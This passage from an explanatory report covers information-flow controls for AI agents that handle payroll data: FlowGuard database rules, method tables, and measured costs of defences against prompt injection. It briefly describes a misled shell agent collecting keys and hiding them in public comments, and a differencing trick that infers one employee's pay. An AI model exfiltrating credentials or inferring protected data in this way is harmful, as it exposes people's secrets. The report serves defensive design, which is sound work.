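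Fewer requests would help more. Zhou and Zhang suggest that one approval cover all the calls that carry out the same decision, as long as its conditions still hold. If the payroll officer approves sending the May payslips to the company's accountant, the agent shouldn't need a new approval for each file. They also suggest that the agent first look for a way to do the task within its existing permissions. If it needs more, the request should state what extra access it would allow and whether a less intrusive plan exists.

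Tests of Prudentia and GAAP suggest that planning around the rules and saving the user's earlier answers can greatly reduce the number of requests to the user. Both tests simulated the user's decisions, so they don't measure how carefully people read the requests that remain.

### Putting the rules in the database

Labelling each tool separately is a lot of work if most of the sensitive data sit in one database. Summers and colleagues propose that the database enforce the rules itself, an approach they call Data Flow Control. An administrator writes a rule once, and the database applies it to every query, whether from an agent or a person.

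Their early version, FlowGuard, keeps the agent's freedom to write its own queries. Suppose the payroll office lets an agent publish average salaries, but only for groups of at least three people. Based on one of the paper's examples, the rule could look like this:

```
POLICY OVER payslips
CONSTRAINT count(distinct employee) >= 3
ON FAIL KILL ROW
```

The agent then asks for the average salary in each department. Twelve people work in sales, and only Ana and Ben work in legal. FlowGuard changes the query so that the database also counts the employees included in each average, then removes any row with fewer than three. The agent receives the average for sales and nothing for legal. A stricter rule could cancel the whole query instead.

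Ordinary access control can't express this rule. It can open or close the payslip table to the agent, but it can't allow only some of the results computed from it. FlowGuard's rules concern a result's provenance, meaning the stored rows it came from. Summers and colleagues write this as a formula in which + joins rows that contribute to the same result and × joins rows matched from different tables. If a and b are Ana's and Ben's payslips, and d is the legal department's entry in another table, the legal average has the provenance

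a × d + b × d.

The formula contains two payslips, but the rule requires three. Computing such formulas for every result can make a query many times slower. FlowGuard avoids this by adding only the count the rule requires.

Summers and colleagues measured how much FlowGuard slowed a selection of queries from TPC-H, a standard database benchmark, when enforcing a rule that removed results based on fewer than 1,500 rows. Most queries took almost no extra time, and some ran faster than without the rule. FlowGuard added at most a tenth of the overhead of two methods that record provenance in full. The test didn't involve an agent and used only one simple rule, whereas a large organisation might have thousands. In the researchers' early experiments, rules that combine several tables slowed queries considerably.

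FlowGuard also checks each query separately, which leaves the payroll office exposed to a well-known trick. If the agent asks for the total pay of twelve sales staff and then for the total of eleven of them, both queries satisfy the rule. If the totals are 31,200 and 28,700, the agent can work out that the twelfth person earns 2,500. Summers and colleagues list rules that cover a series of queries as future work. FlowGuard also doesn't track results after they leave the database, so the agent still needs labels or another control on what it sends.

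### Which jobs suit which method

The table matches common jobs with the methods that suit them best.

| Job | Suitable method | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Calling a service with a key | Credential proxy | Any action the key permits, and the data the service returns |
| Moving records, such as sending out payslips | Handles or variables, with a list of readers for each record | Who receives a record and when; mistakes the policy permits |
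| Fixed computations, such as finding low salaries | Checked code, as in TACIT or CaMeL, or rules in the database | The released results, including what someone can work out from several of them |
| Summarising confidential text | A quarantined model on the organisation's own computer, with the text's label on the summary | Errors that the main model can't notice; reworded secrets if someone relaxes the label |
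| Open-ended research | A label on the whole context, with confidential reading in a separate branch | Everything the main model reads, to its provider; the contents of permitted searches |
| Coding with a shell | An isolated environment with a firewall and a credential proxy | The source code, to the model's provider; anything the agent can post on approved sites |

Tasks that involve calling services or moving records are the best candidates because the agent's steps rarely depend on the hidden contents. For payslips, Microsoft's gateway is better suited than its Agent Framework because the gateway can handle lists of readers, while the framework's three levels don't distinguish Ana's payslip from Ben's.

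Fixed computations also work well if the office decides in advance which results to release. Summaries require a local model good enough for the text, and someone allowed to read the summary should check it.

Open-ended research is a poor fit for this approach. The agent has to read one document to decide what to look for next, so it can't do the research if the documents are hidden. If it mixes confidential files with web searches, a strict label blocks further searches once it has read a confidential file. Splitting the work between two agents helps. One can search the web before anyone opens the confidential files, and the other can then read the findings and the files together without web access. If the second agent needs more from the web, a person may have to start another round.

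A shell, which lets an agent run almost any command on a computer, is the hardest case for labels. A single command can read hundreds of files and start other programs, but the tracker receives only the text that comes back. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warns that a misled agent with a shell can collect keys from settings files and logs, then upload them or hide them in public comments. GitHub therefore runs the agent in an isolated container. Web traffic passes through a firewall, calls to MCP tools go through a gateway, and requests to the model go through a proxy.

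Running an agent in a restricted container limits where data can go without tracking what the data contain. This works only if every route out of the container is blocked, and many developers run agents outside such containers. GitHub turns on a firewall by default for its cloud agent, while Copilot CLI, which runs on the developer's machine, relies on asking for approval before it changes files or runs commands. TACIT would replace the shell with code that a compiler checks, but the developer would have to switch off the agent's usual tools and list every folder that contains secrets.

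### What the protection costs

The next table lists the drawbacks measured in tests of these systems. The tests used different models and tasks, and the systems protect against different threats, so the figures can't be used to rank the systems.

| System | Main threat | Test | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureClaw | An attacker who controls the agent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o mini | Tasks completed fell from 70% to 61% |
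| FIDES | Injected text | AgentDojo, o1 | Tasks completed fell from about 84% to 61% |
| FIDES | Injected text | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 1.5 to 3.3 cents per task, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 for a basic planner with labels |
| CaMeL | Injected text | AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | Successful attempts fell from 32 to 18 of 48 when policies were on |
| Randori (LLMbda) | Injected text | AgentDojo banking, GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 attempts succeeded, compared with 32 for CaMeL without policies |
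| TACIT | A hostile hosted model | τ²-bench, three models | 0.3% to 7.9% of code snippets needed a retry |
| GAAP | A hostile model or provider | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 2.9 times the cost and 6.7 times the time per task |
| RTBAS | Injected text and accidental leaks | AgentDojo banking | About twice the cost and time |
| FlowSeal | Outsiders who talk the agent into leaking | Simulated requests for private data | About 2 cents more per run, and 37% slower |
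| FlowGuard | Queries that break data rules | TPC-H, no agent | Almost no extra time for most queries |

Checking a rule is fast. Microsoft says its Agent Governance Toolkit, a separate open-source product that checks agents' actions, does so in less than a millisecond. Most of the added expense in the table comes from extra model calls, longer plans and additional attempts. These costs may fall as models get cheaper and plan better, but tasks that fail because a policy forbids them may still fail with a better model.

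The table leaves out staff time, which none of these tests measured over months of real use. GAAP's developers needed only minutes to describe each tool server, but they knew their system well. An organisation also has to update labels when a tool changes, investigate refusals and answer approval requests. A payroll office with three tools and one database could probably manage this work. For a company with hundreds of tools, the staff time could cost more than the additional computing.
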